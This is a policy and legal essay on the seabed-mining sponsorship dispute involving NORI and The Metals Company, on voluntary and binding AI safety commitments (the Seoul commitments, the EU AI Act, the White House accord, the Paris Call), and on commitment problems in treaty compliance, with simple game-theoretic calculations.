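The judges held that a sponsor must do its utmost to make its contractor comply, but does not have to guarantee compliance. The riskier the activity, the more the sponsor must do. It has to adopt and enforce laws and regulations, and a private contract with the company is not enough. The sponsor also has some duties of its own, including making sure that the company assesses its effects on the environment.

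Nauru had hoped developing countries would have lighter duties. The judges decided rich and poor sponsors generally have the same duties, because otherwise companies would register in whichever country had the weakest rules. They called such countries sponsors "of convenience".

A sponsor is liable only if it fails in its own duty and that failure causes damage. If it has done what the convention requires and the contractor cannot pay, the victims may receive nothing. The judges acknowledged this gap and suggested the Authority consider a compensation fund. NORI signed a fifteen-year exploration contract in July 2011.

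### The Metals Company goes to Washington

NORI now belongs to The Metals Company (TMC), a Canadian firm. In April 2025 President Trump ordered American agencies to speed up seabed mining, including in international waters. According to Alberts and Alegría's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, a new American subsidiary, TMC USA, applied shortly afterwards to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) for two exploration licences and a commercial mining permit.

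The United States has not joined the law of the sea convention and relies on a 1980 statute that allows it to license its citizens and companies to mine the international seabed. NOAA told Alberts and Alegría that such mining is a freedom of the high seas, subject to reasonable regard for other states' interests. The International Seabed Authority, the European Commission and some Chinese authorities dispute this.

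In January 2026 NOAA began accepting combined applications for a licence and a permit, and TMC USA submitted one the next day. It increased the area it wanted to mine from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres. TMC's subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga have contracts with the Authority for part of this area, according to The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026).

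This exposed a weakness in sponsorship, because the parent company could seek the same minerals through a different subsidiary in a country outside the convention. NORI had signed a contract with the Authority and Nauru had joined the convention, but neither the parent nor TMC USA had such a contract.

#### The Authority's inquiry

The Authority's Council opened an inquiry in July 2025. The following January, the Authority asked all 21 of its contractors whether anything put them at risk of breaking their contracts, and all said no. In March its expert commission asked NORI whether it had directly or indirectly contributed to the appropriation of seabed resources outside the convention, and whether it had shared exploration data with outsiders. The commission was checking whether NORI had helped TMC USA, because a contractor must obey the convention even if its sister company is not bound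 by it.

TMC had already said that its subsidiaries were in full compliance (RNZ, 2025). NORI and TMC's Tongan subsidiary sued the Authority in June 2026. NORI complained that the Authority had identified it as a compliance risk without due process and had not properly explained the inquiry.

The resulting order, ITLOS's *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026), came from the first contentious proceedings brought in the Seabed Disputes Chamber. A director of NORI had given the company's representative "full powers" to act for it, the term states use for the authority they give their treaty negotiators. Nauru also spoke at the hearing, as NORI's sponsor. The judges accepted that NORI was a party to a contract with the Authority and could bring its case before them. They also stressed that a contractor's authority to explore derives from the convention and is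 inseparable from it. A company can therefore sue an international organisation in an international court, but only because a treaty between states allows it.

On 18 July the judges unanimously ordered the Authority to follow due process and give NORI the information it needed to answer the questions. ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026) shows that they did not grant NORI's request to suspend the inquiry. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026) presents the orders as a practical way for contractors to challenge the Authority at an early stage. That seems right, but the law firm overstates the ruling when it says the Chamber "confirmed its jurisdiction". The judges found only that they appeared to have jurisdiction, which is enough for a temporary order.

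NORI's contract was due to expire four days later. On 20 July the International Seabed Authority (2026) extended it for five years. Greenpeace International (2026), which campaigns against seabed mining, objected that the Council had rewarded TMC and set no clear deadline for finishing the inquiry. The missing deadline is a serious problem, since the inquiry was already a year old. The extension is easier to defend, because if the contract had lapsed, the Authority would have lost much of its power over NORI before deciding whether NORI had done anything wrong.

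#### Where the dispute stood in late 2026

By November 2026 the American route had not produced a permit. NOAA had certified one of TMC USA's exploration applications, meaning it considered the company qualified and its plans adequate. Two conservation groups sued over the certification on 30 September, arguing that NOAA had withheld documents from the public, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

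NOAA expected to decide by mid-December whether to certify the combined application. The Metals Company's *TMC Provides Third Quarter 2026 Corporate Update* (2026) makes clear that this decision covered only certification, and that the company expected the permit itself before the last quarter of 2027. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) mistakenly described the December decision as one on the licence and permit themselves. Commercial seabed mining had not yet begun anywhere.

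It is therefore too early to conclude that sponsorship has failed to prevent unauthorised mining, but it has given the sponsor little reason to be strict. According to Greenpeace International, Nauru and NORI revised their sponsorship agreement in May 2025 so that Nauru would receive payments if TMC USA mined under an American permit. PINA, a Pacific news service, reported that Nauru's ambassador welcomed the recommendation to extend NORI's contract. Under the 2011 opinion, Nauru has the same legal duties as a rich sponsor, but it still depends on the company it is supposed to supervise.

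The convention has a possible remedy. If a company has the nationality of one member state but another member state or its nationals effectively control it, both states must sponsor it. Canada is a member, so it might have to sponsor NORI too if control meant ownership. In practice, the Authority has generally accepted a company's registration and the sponsor's assurance that it controls the company, without looking for the parent company that makes the decisions. A stricter test would give the Authority a second sponsor, probably a richer one with less need of TMC's payments.

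Other states can also put pressure on TMC USA through the firms it needs. Allseas, a Swiss-Dutch company, has agreed to provide the technology for TMC USA's mining operation, and Switzerland and the Netherlands have joined the convention. Greenpeace International argues that member states must stop their companies from taking part. The convention also forbids its members to recognise rights over minerals that anyone has taken from the Area without following the convention's rules, so TMC USA might have trouble selling its metals in member states.

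At the Authority's July 2026 meetings, members unanimously reaffirmed its exclusive mandate over mining in the Area and discussed asking the Chamber for an opinion on activities outside the convention, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). Such an opinion would not bind TMC USA, but Switzerland and the Netherlands could find it harder to let Allseas do the work.

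## What have AI developers and states signed so far?

A treaty between states gave NORI the right to take the International Seabed Authority to court, but no AI developer has comparable standing. AI companies have signed several texts since 2024, some alongside presidents and prime ministers, but none of those signatures made a company a party to an international agreement. European Union law comes closest to creating a binding promise, because it lets a regulator turn a company's offer into an obligation.

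| Instrument | Who is committed | Main duties | Legal force | Who enforces it | How to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | States and the European Union | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law in the use of AI | A treaty, binding on those that ratify once it is in force | The parties, through reports and meetings | Notice of about three months |
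| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Twenty companies | Publish a safety framework with limits on severe risks | Non-binding | Nobody | No procedure |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU | Document models, respect copyright, manage severe risks | Voluntary, but a recognised way to comply with a binding regulation | European Commission | A company can drop the code, but not the regulation |
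| Commitments under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act | The company that offers them | Whatever safeguards it has offered | Binding under EU law if the Commission so decides | European Commission | The Commission or an EU court must lift the decision |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies, with President Trump as co-signatory | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, a board committee | Non-binding | Each company's own board | No procedure |
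| Paris Call, November 2026 | States, companies and research groups | Common evaluations, incident reports, shutdown mechanisms | Non-binding | Nobody | No procedure |
| Trump–Xi understandings, September and November 2026 | The United States and China | In September, a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue | Apparently political | Nobody | Either side can stop taking part |

### The Council of Europe's convention

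The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its convention on AI for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed on the first day. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council members, and a year later it had none.

Companies cannot join the convention. A state that ratifies it must apply its principles to public authorities and to private firms acting for them. For other private firms, the state only has to "address" the risks, and it may choose how. The convention also generally excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights or democracy, so it would usually not cover a training run inside a laboratory. It excludes national defence altogether. Even if every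 signatory ratified it, the convention would have little bearing on the training cap used as an example in these sections.

### The Seoul commitments and Anthropic's revision

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in February 2025, setting thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

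Each company chose its own thresholds, and no one was responsible for checking them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025, which left eight signatories without one. Those eight faced no legal consequences because no government or rival had a claim against them.

A developer can also change its framework after publishing it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. In it, the company promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that promise with published safety plans and risk reports. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

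There is a reasonable argument for the change. If a careful developer stops while its rivals continue, less careful developers will still build the dangerous models. States make the same argument against disarming alone. But competition was foreseeable in 2023, and a promise to pause is mainly useful when pausing would put the developer at a disadvantage. The revision is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which contain no exception for a developer whose rivals are close behind. Anthropic did not need the consent of any government or other signatory to make the change.

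However, a California law in force since January 2026 barred it from making the change secretly. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change within thirty days. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company can still weaken its promise, but until it does, the law requires it to follow the version it has published.

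### How the EU can make a company's offer binding

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on companies that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out ways to meet those duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

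A company that signs the code is choosing an approved way to comply with the Act, and does not become a party to an agreement with the EU. Meta has not signed the code but must still obey the Act, and a signatory that abandons the code must comply in some other way. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

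Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to request safeguards from a provider when its own evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. The Commission may first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments during that dialogue to reduce the risk, the Commission may make them binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The provider then cannot change those commitments on its own, as it could change a policy on its website.

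The Commission has long had a similar power in competition law. In 2009 Microsoft offered to let Windows users choose their web browser from a menu, and the Commission made the offer binding. Microsoft failed to show the menu to about 15 million users between May 2011 and July 2012, and in 2013 the Commission fined it €561 million.

The AI Act is slightly less clear than competition law about what happens when a company breaks a commitment it offered. Competition law names broken commitments as a ground for fines. The AI Act's list of offences includes infringing the Act and failing to comply with a measure the Commission has requested, but it does not expressly mention broken commitments. The Commission would probably argue that one of the listed offences covers them.

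Even a commitment under Article 93 does not make the company a party in the sense used here, because the obligation comes from a decision under EU law and a neighbouring state outside the EU could not invoke it. The power also depends on the company wanting to sell in Europe, and a developer that keeps a model for internal use may never place it on the EU market.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and representatives of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI signed for their companies, and co-founder Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI.

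In the one-page accord, each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment and to ensure they do not break into technical systems. An internal team must check that these controls work, and an independent outsider must also assess them. A committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, an article on the conservative news site The Western Journal, quotes much of the text, including an acknowledgement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

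Trump has the authority to represent the United States in making a treaty, but the accord is not one because no other state took part. It may not be a contract either. American contract law normally requires each side to give something in exchange for the other's promise, but all four layers of control are duties of the companies. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described the accord as voluntary.

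As with other pledges, a company that misled its customers about keeping the accord could still face a deception case, in this instance brought by the Federal Trade Commission. A company that announced it had decided not to hire an auditor would be much less likely to face one.

The duty to use an outside assessor is firmer than most earlier pledges, but companies have considerable freedom in how they carry it out. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the government has not appointed a common auditor, and there is no single testing method. Each company can therefore pick its assessor, and two companies could both report success after very different tests. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which might narrow the differences.

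In November it was too early to judge whether the accord had changed anything, because the deadlines of 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 were still ahead. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, also describes a new "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, announced on 4 October. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. It could recommend turning the four layers into law, though the president has described his approach as corporate "self-policing".

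### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security came out of a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron on 9 November 2026. Both states and developers signed it, so it looks more like a joint international agreement than the other texts do. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the French presidency called it the first declaration to gather commitments from AI companies to a coordinated international response. This somewhat overstates what was new, since companies had made commitments in Seoul two years earlier, which the Paris text refers to. The new element was that governments and developers committed themselves in the same document.

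#### Who signed, and which text

The official lists of signatories to the Paris declaration on AI safety and security differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands), ten companies and four civil-society signatories, and says the declaration is open to new endorsements. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It lists only nine companies, omitting Sakana AI, a Japanese developer on the Canadian list. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI are on both lists.

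The published versions also differ in wording. In the Élysée's version of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the participants agree on the urgency of results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Dutch government's version has the same words, but Canada's omits "verification". Canada appears to have published its version about an hour before France did, so the word may have been a late addition.

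This is a minor problem for a political declaration, but it would be a serious one for a treaty, because verification is often the hardest part to negotiate. States making a treaty therefore settle on a definitive text before anyone is bound by it, a step the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties calls authentication.

#### What they promised

Developers have the clearest duties. They "commit" to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms that can shut down model operations "within their control", including during training and internal use. The shutdown commitment is useful for frontier training, but it does not cover stolen copies or models the developer has released for anyone to run. Developers also agree to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices. The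 shorter White House accord has no such qualification, which makes it stronger on outside audits.

Governments mostly take on softer duties. They "recognize the need" for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage. They do commit to offering confidential channels for whistleblowers. Governments and developers together promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a public repository of non-sensitive results, and better sharing of information about serious incidents. They agree only to explore whether a new international mechanism for cooperation would help.

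All the signatories also undertake to ensure strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. This may be the most consequential sentence in the declaration, but its effect depends on each country's standards, and it requires nothing where a country has none.

#### Is anyone a party to it?

Neither the companies nor the states are parties to the declaration. It has no clause on entry into force and no procedures for ratification, withdrawal or settling disputes. A treaty can lack some of these, but their absence here fits the rest of the text, which reads as a plan for cooperation. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* describes the declaration as non-binding, which is almost certainly right.

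Unlike an AI developer, a state can sometimes bind itself under international law by a public statement alone. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had done so by announcing that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The rule requires a clear intention to be bound, and the Paris Call is too loosely worded to show one. If the French government later made a precise public promise to shut down dangerous training runs, that might create a legal obligation, though the same promise from Mistral AI would not create one under international law.

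*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had signed both the Paris Call and the White House accord by then.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

An understanding between the United States and China would cover the two countries with most of the leading developers. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the American government announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

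The two governments described the result differently. In the American account, reported by Axios, both sides had agreed on the term "super intelligence". Beijing said that it valued Washington's use of the term, which falls short of adopting it, and its statement of 26 September called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The disagreement over the name is minor, but it shows why two separate announcements are a weak basis for an agreement. In a dispute about what counts as an "incident", the parties would first have to settle whose account to use.

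An agreement can be binding even if the parties give separate accounts of it. The International Court of Justice has considered two similar cases. In the 1970s, Greece argued that a joint communiqué with Turkey committed both countries to taking a dispute over the Aegean seabed to court. The court ruled in 1978 that a communiqué could be a treaty, but that the terms and circumstances of this one showed no such commitment. In 1994, it found that the signed minutes of a meeting between the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain were a binding agreement. Bahrain's minister said he had never meant to conclude a treaty, but the court held that his private intentions could not change the fact that he had signed a text recording commitments his government had accepted.

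An agreement to keep talking and to open a channel looks much more like the Greek case. The same test applies to the further understanding that Trump and Xi reached on 19 November, which would have to include agreed wording that expresses an obligation. A warm description of the meeting from either capital would not be enough. Both presidents had full authority to bind their states, so if the understandings are non-binding, it is because the two governments wanted that.

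Neither understanding imposed a duty on any company. If Washington promised to report serious incidents to Beijing, it would still need legal power to make OpenAI or Google tell it about them.

### Are voluntary pledges worth having?

Critics doubt that these promises will change what companies do. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the contents of the Paris Call, but that it would "never work" without regulators to follow it up. Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, also said it was weak, and notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* questioned how effective the commitments could be without the United States and China.

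*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman et al., 2025) scored sixteen companies on the promises they had made to the Biden administration in 2023. The average score was a little over half. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. But the researchers could score only what companies had disclosed, so a company with excellent security would have scored badly if it had published nothing about it. The results are therefore better evidence of poor transparency than of broken promises.

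More worryingly, a pledge could take the place of a law. Crowell & Moring describe the White House accord as a light approach that the administration chose amid mounting calls for regulation. If Congress concludes that the companies are already handling the matter and passes no law, the accord could leave the public worse off than having no accord. The signatories would also have less to fear from breaking it.

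One argument for pledges is that they take effect quickly. The Council of Europe's convention received no ratifications in its first year, while any effect the White House accord has had began on the day it was signed. Pledges also apply directly to the people who run the training, whereas a treaty affects them only after a government has passed a law and found inspectors who understand the work. The Seoul commitments also included developers from both the United States and China at a time when no treaty on frontier AI included either country.

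Pledges can also become law, as happened in the trade in hazardous chemicals. From 1989 governments followed a voluntary procedure for consenting to imports of certain pesticides and industrial chemicals. They turned it into a treaty in 1998, which entered into force in 2004. The move from pledge to law has been faster with AI. In Seoul companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and about sixteen months later California passed the law that requires the largest developers to do so. California might have passed it anyway, but the companies could hardly claim that the requirement was impossible when many of them already met it.

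A narrow pledge has some advantage over an ambitious one because it is easier to turn into law. A legislature could copy the duty to hire an outside auditor into a statute almost unchanged, once it had decided who may act as an auditor and what happens if the company refuses. It could do very little with a promise to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

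## Why does weak control make a promise unreliable?

A government with weak control may be unable to make its own side keep a promise. If it also expects to lose power soon, it has less reason to keep the promise while it still can. Both problems can arise even when the treaty is valid.

Suppose the laboratory in the training-cap example exceeds the cap a year after the treaty takes effect. The government may have wanted the larger model and told the laboratory to go ahead. It may have ordered the laboratory to stop, but nobody obeyed. Or a coup or an election may have replaced the government that signed, and the new one may not care about the cap. The neighbours see the same training run in each case, but a response that works in one may be useless in another.

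### When a party changes its mind

A commitment problem exists when a deal would benefit both sides but one of them cannot assure the other that it will keep the deal later. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, used this idea to explain why states fight. War is costly for both sides, so they should prefer to divide whatever they are fighting over. Sometimes they can't, because neither has reason to believe the division will last.

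One of Fearon's main cases is a state whose power is growing. In a numerical illustration of his model, two states share something worth 1 a year. Each values next year's share at 90 percent of this year's, so owning all of it forever is worth 10. The winner of a war would take all of it. The two states are equally strong today, but from next year the rising state would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war. Fighting would reduce the declining state's payoff by 2.

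If the declining state fights now, it can expect 5 minus 2, or 3. An even split forever would give it 5. But from next year the rising state could demand 80 percent, because fighting would then get the declining state no more than the remaining 20 percent. Even if the rising state gave up its whole share in the first year, the declining state could expect only 2.8 in total. It therefore attacks, although both states would prefer the even split.

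Both governments in this example have complete control of their states and understand each other's motives, so a commitment problem can arise without weak control. The size and speed of the shift in power cause the problem. If the rising state's chance of winning rose only to 52 percent, the declining state could get as much as 3.5 by accepting, and it would not attack.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* is about armies, but *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies its reasoning to states racing to build superintelligent AI. The essay argues that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state succeeds. How well this argument holds depends on whether AI would shift power as abruptly as the essay assumes.

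### When a party cannot deliver

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, called it "involuntary defection" when a negotiator breaks a promise because his own side will not ratify it. He used "ratify" much more broadly than treaty lawyers do, to cover any decision at home that an agreement needs before it can work. If a government agrees to an austerity programme with the International Monetary Fund and the trade unions refuse to cooperate, ratification has failed, whether or not parliament voted. By the same reasoning, ratification of a training cap fails if engineers ignore it.

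Putnam's main example was an economic summit in Bonn in 1978. Germany promised extra public spending and tax cuts worth 1 percent of its national product, Japan promised to pursue faster growth, and President Carter promised to lift controls on American oil prices. Germany and Japan enacted their parts more than six months before Carter acted on oil. He could have taken their concessions and done nothing, but he kept his promise. According to Putnam, the negotiators worried much less about cheating than about whether Carter could get his energy policy past his opponents at home.

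The countries at Bonn were allies who expected to keep meeting, so the case is weak evidence about how far rivals can trust each other. But it shows that even among rich democracies with strong governments, the main concern can be whether each government can deliver what it promises.

Negotiators also have a reason to misrepresent how weak their control is. A negotiator who can plausibly say his parliament would never accept a concession may get better terms, and one who deliberately broke a promise may claim he had no choice. The Taliban, for example, said they had no information that al-Qaeda's leader was living in Kabul. Outsiders had good reason to doubt this but could not easily disprove it.

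### What punishment can deter

Punishment works by changing someone's choice. A government tempted to let its laboratory exceed the cap can weigh the value of the new model against the sanctions it would face. But sanctions can't change the outcome this way if the government has already ordered the laboratory to stop and the laboratory has ignored it. They may even make matters worse if they take away money the government needs for inspectors.

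Punishment can still make a weak government's promises more reliable. A government that will suffer sanctions whoever is at fault has a reason to hire inspectors in advance and to refuse promises it can't keep. But this works only up to the limit of what the government can do. Beyond that, the threat mostly deters honest governments from joining. If a government has a 20 percent chance of losing control however hard it tries, and the sanction would do it 10 units of harm, joining brings an expected loss of 2 units from sanctions.

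Other states therefore find it hard to decide when to accept weakness as an excuse. If they always accept it, governments that cheat will claim it too, but if they never do, they will punish some governments for violations those governments tried to prevent.

Punishment also works poorly when a different government has taken over. The leader who signed the treaty may be dead or in exile when sanctions are imposed. The sanctions affect a successor who may have opposed the treaty from the start and may have come to power by promising to leave it. The threat of sanctions can still work if the successor values trade or good relations enough, but it has to outweigh a stronger desire to break the promise.

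### How much risk can another state accept?

A simple calculation shows how reliable control would need to be. Suppose another state is deciding whether to join the cap and restrain its own laboratories. The signatory's control fails with probability *q*. If control holds, the joining state gains *b* from mutual restraint. If control fails, the joining state has held back while the other side did not, and it loses *L*. Staying out is worth zero. Joining pays on average if

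(1 − *q*)*b* − *qL* > 0, which means *q* < *b*/(*b* + *L*).

If *b* is 1 and *L* is 9, the limit is 10 percent. If the joining state discovered the failure early enough to resume its own training, *L* might fall to 3, which would raise the limit to 25 percent.

| Chance that control fails | Average gain from joining if *L* = 9 | Average gain from joining if *L* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
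| 10% | 0 | 0.6 |
| 20% | −1.0 | 0.2 |
| 25% | −1.5 | 0 |
| 30% | −2.0 | −0.2 |

The formula shows why states may reasonably reject a partner who would probably keep its word. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a state would lose nine times as much from a broken promise as it would gain from a kept one, so 85 percent reliability is too low.

The calculation makes strong assumptions. It covers a single period, in which control either holds completely or fails completely. The joining state knows *q*, cares only about its average result, and cannot change *q* by joining. The signatory complies whenever it is in control. *L* counts only the extra harm the joining state suffers because it held back. If the laboratory would have trained the forbidden model with or without a treaty, *L* does not include the damage from that model.

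The signatory may also cheat or be replaced. If cheating, replacement and loss of control each have an independent 5 percent chance of happening, the chance that at least one occurs is about 14 percent. That exceeds the 10 percent limit, even though each risk alone would be within it.

### What changes when the parties meet again

Repeated dealing is the usual remedy for cheating, because a party that cheats loses the benefits of future cooperation. It helps much less when a party breaks a promise because it has lost control.

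Suppose the joining state renews the agreement every year until control fails, and then leaves for good. If it values next year's results at a fraction δ of this year's, the agreement as a whole is worth

*V* = [(1 − *q*)*b* − *qL*] / [1 − δ(1 − *q*)].

The numerator is the one-year result, and the denominator is always positive. A deal that was worth joining for one year is therefore worth more over many years, but one that was too risky for one year is still too risky, so the limit on *q* does not change.

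Repetition also lets the joining state learn how reliable its partner is, but slowly. A signatory with a 20 percent chance of losing control each year would still go three years without a failure about half the time.

Repeated benefits can give a signatory that has a choice a strong reason to comply, but only if it expects to remain in control long enough to receive them. Suppose compliance is worth 1 a year to a government that values next year at 90 percent of this year. Cheating would bring it a single extra gain of 5 but end the agreement, losing it future benefits worth 9, so it complies. If the same government has a 30 percent chance of losing power each year and does not care what happens afterwards, those future benefits are worth only about 1.7, so it cheats.

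Unstable control makes both deliberate cheating and accidental failure more likely. A minister who expects a coup within months may see little point in protecting his country's reputation, even if he can still give orders to the laboratory.

Repeated dealing also fails to deter cheating if the injured side may not survive to retaliate. Fearon compared this to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back, leaving him unable to retaliate. A training cap would resemble this case only if one forbidden model could give its owner a permanent and decisive advantage. If rivals could catch up within a year, the situation would be much more like an ordinary trade dispute.

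### Do states break treaties because they are weak?

Scholars have disagreed since the 1990s about how many treaty breaches are deliberate. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that few are, and that breaches more often happen because the text is ambiguous, the state lacks the capacity to comply, or the changes the treaty requires take longer than expected.

"On Compliance" (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) compares two kinds of obligation. Any government, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because only states run such tests. But a promise to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 percent depends on power companies and drivers, so the government has to pass a law, write detailed regulations, and find the money and experts to enforce them. A cap on AI training would resemble the test ban if the state trained all the country's models itself, and the sulphur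 promise if private laboratories trained them.

Chayes and Chayes's best evidence comes from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Four years after states signed it, only about half its members had fully met the requirement to report how much of the chemicals they used. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that lacked the technical knowledge to collect the figures. Wealth does not always solve the problem. Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme obtained equipment from suppliers in the United States and West Germany, where one would expect export controls to be strongest.

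*On Compliance* does not show how common each cause of noncompliance is. Chayes and Chayes said that nobody could measure the general level of compliance, and they treated states' willingness to comply as a useful working assumption. Their examples are good evidence that incapacity causes some breaches, but weaker evidence that it causes most of them.

#### The reply from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom

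In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accepted that states generally complied with agreements, but doubted that this showed enforcement was unimportant. They imagined a school orchestra that gives up three-quarters of its rehearsals and makes no more mistakes than before. The school board should check whether the orchestra has switched to easier pieces before deciding that rehearsals are a waste of time. Similarly, states may comply because they mostly promise what they would have done anyway.

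Downs and colleagues compared treaties by their "depth of cooperation", meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They modelled two states that would each charge a 100 percent tariff without an agreement. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent holds if a cheater faces two periods of punishment. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, and even permanent punishment supports a cut of no more than 37.19 percent. The exact figures depend on the payoffs they chose, but it is plausible that deeper promises are generally more tempting to break.

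Although Downs and colleagues did not say so, their model implies that threats could at best hold an unstable government to a shallow promise. A government that expects to lose power after two periods does not expect to suffer any punishment beyond that point.

Their historical evidence is mixed. The SALT II arms treaty, signed by the United States and the Soviet Union in 1979, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent, so both sides could comply without giving up much. In trade, stricter rules came with stronger enforcement. Under the old trade agreement, GATT, members authorised sanctions only once. Its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), authorises retaliation unless every member objects.

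They also found plainly deliberate violations of the naval limits that the great powers agreed in Washington after the First World War. Japan's cruiser *Atago*, for instance, was 20 percent larger than announced. Their most striking example, the battleship *Yamato*, was 95 percent heavier than announced, but it is weaker evidence of a violation because Japan laid it down in 1937, after leaving the treaty.

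The most difficult cases for Downs and colleagues are the late Cold War agreements that removed intermediate-range missiles and cut conventional forces and strategic weapons, because these agreements were deep but had little formal enforcement. Downs and colleagues replied that the Soviet system was disappearing, so the cuts may have been close to what its successor would have chosen anyway. This is reasonable for the 1991 strategic arms treaty but less convincing for the missile treaty, which the two governments signed in 1987.

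Both sides of this debate give reasons to doubt that a government with weak control would keep to a training cap. The cap would require private laboratories to give up something very valuable, so Downs and colleagues would expect strong pressure to cheat. It would also require skilled inspectors and obedient companies, which Chayes and Chayes would expect many governments to lack. Money and technical help could address the lack of inspectors, but they would not persuade a government to comply if it secretly wanted a model that the cap prohibited.

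### What the statistics show

Krishnamurthy's *To Enforce or Manage* tried to test these explanations on a large number of WTO rulings by analysing whether and when countries complied. Governments' political and economic considerations predicted non-compliance better than limits on their capacity did. Countries complied less when their domestic arrangements made them more likely to give in to interest groups.

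This supports Downs and colleagues, but it may not apply elsewhere. A country usually complies with a WTO ruling by changing a tariff, a subsidy or a regulation, which a government can do without controlling anyone in a laboratory or a distant province. The United States and the European Union, which have plenty of administrative capacity, are also among the most frequent defendants. Capacity would probably matter more for a treaty that required inspections in every member state.

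More direct evidence on changes of leader comes from *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel 2009), which studied bilateral military alliances between 1919 and 2001. It checked whether states ended their alliances before the scheduled date after a new leader came to power with support from different domestic interests than the previous leader. Such changes were associated with early endings in non-democracies but had no effect on the probability of an early ending in democracies.

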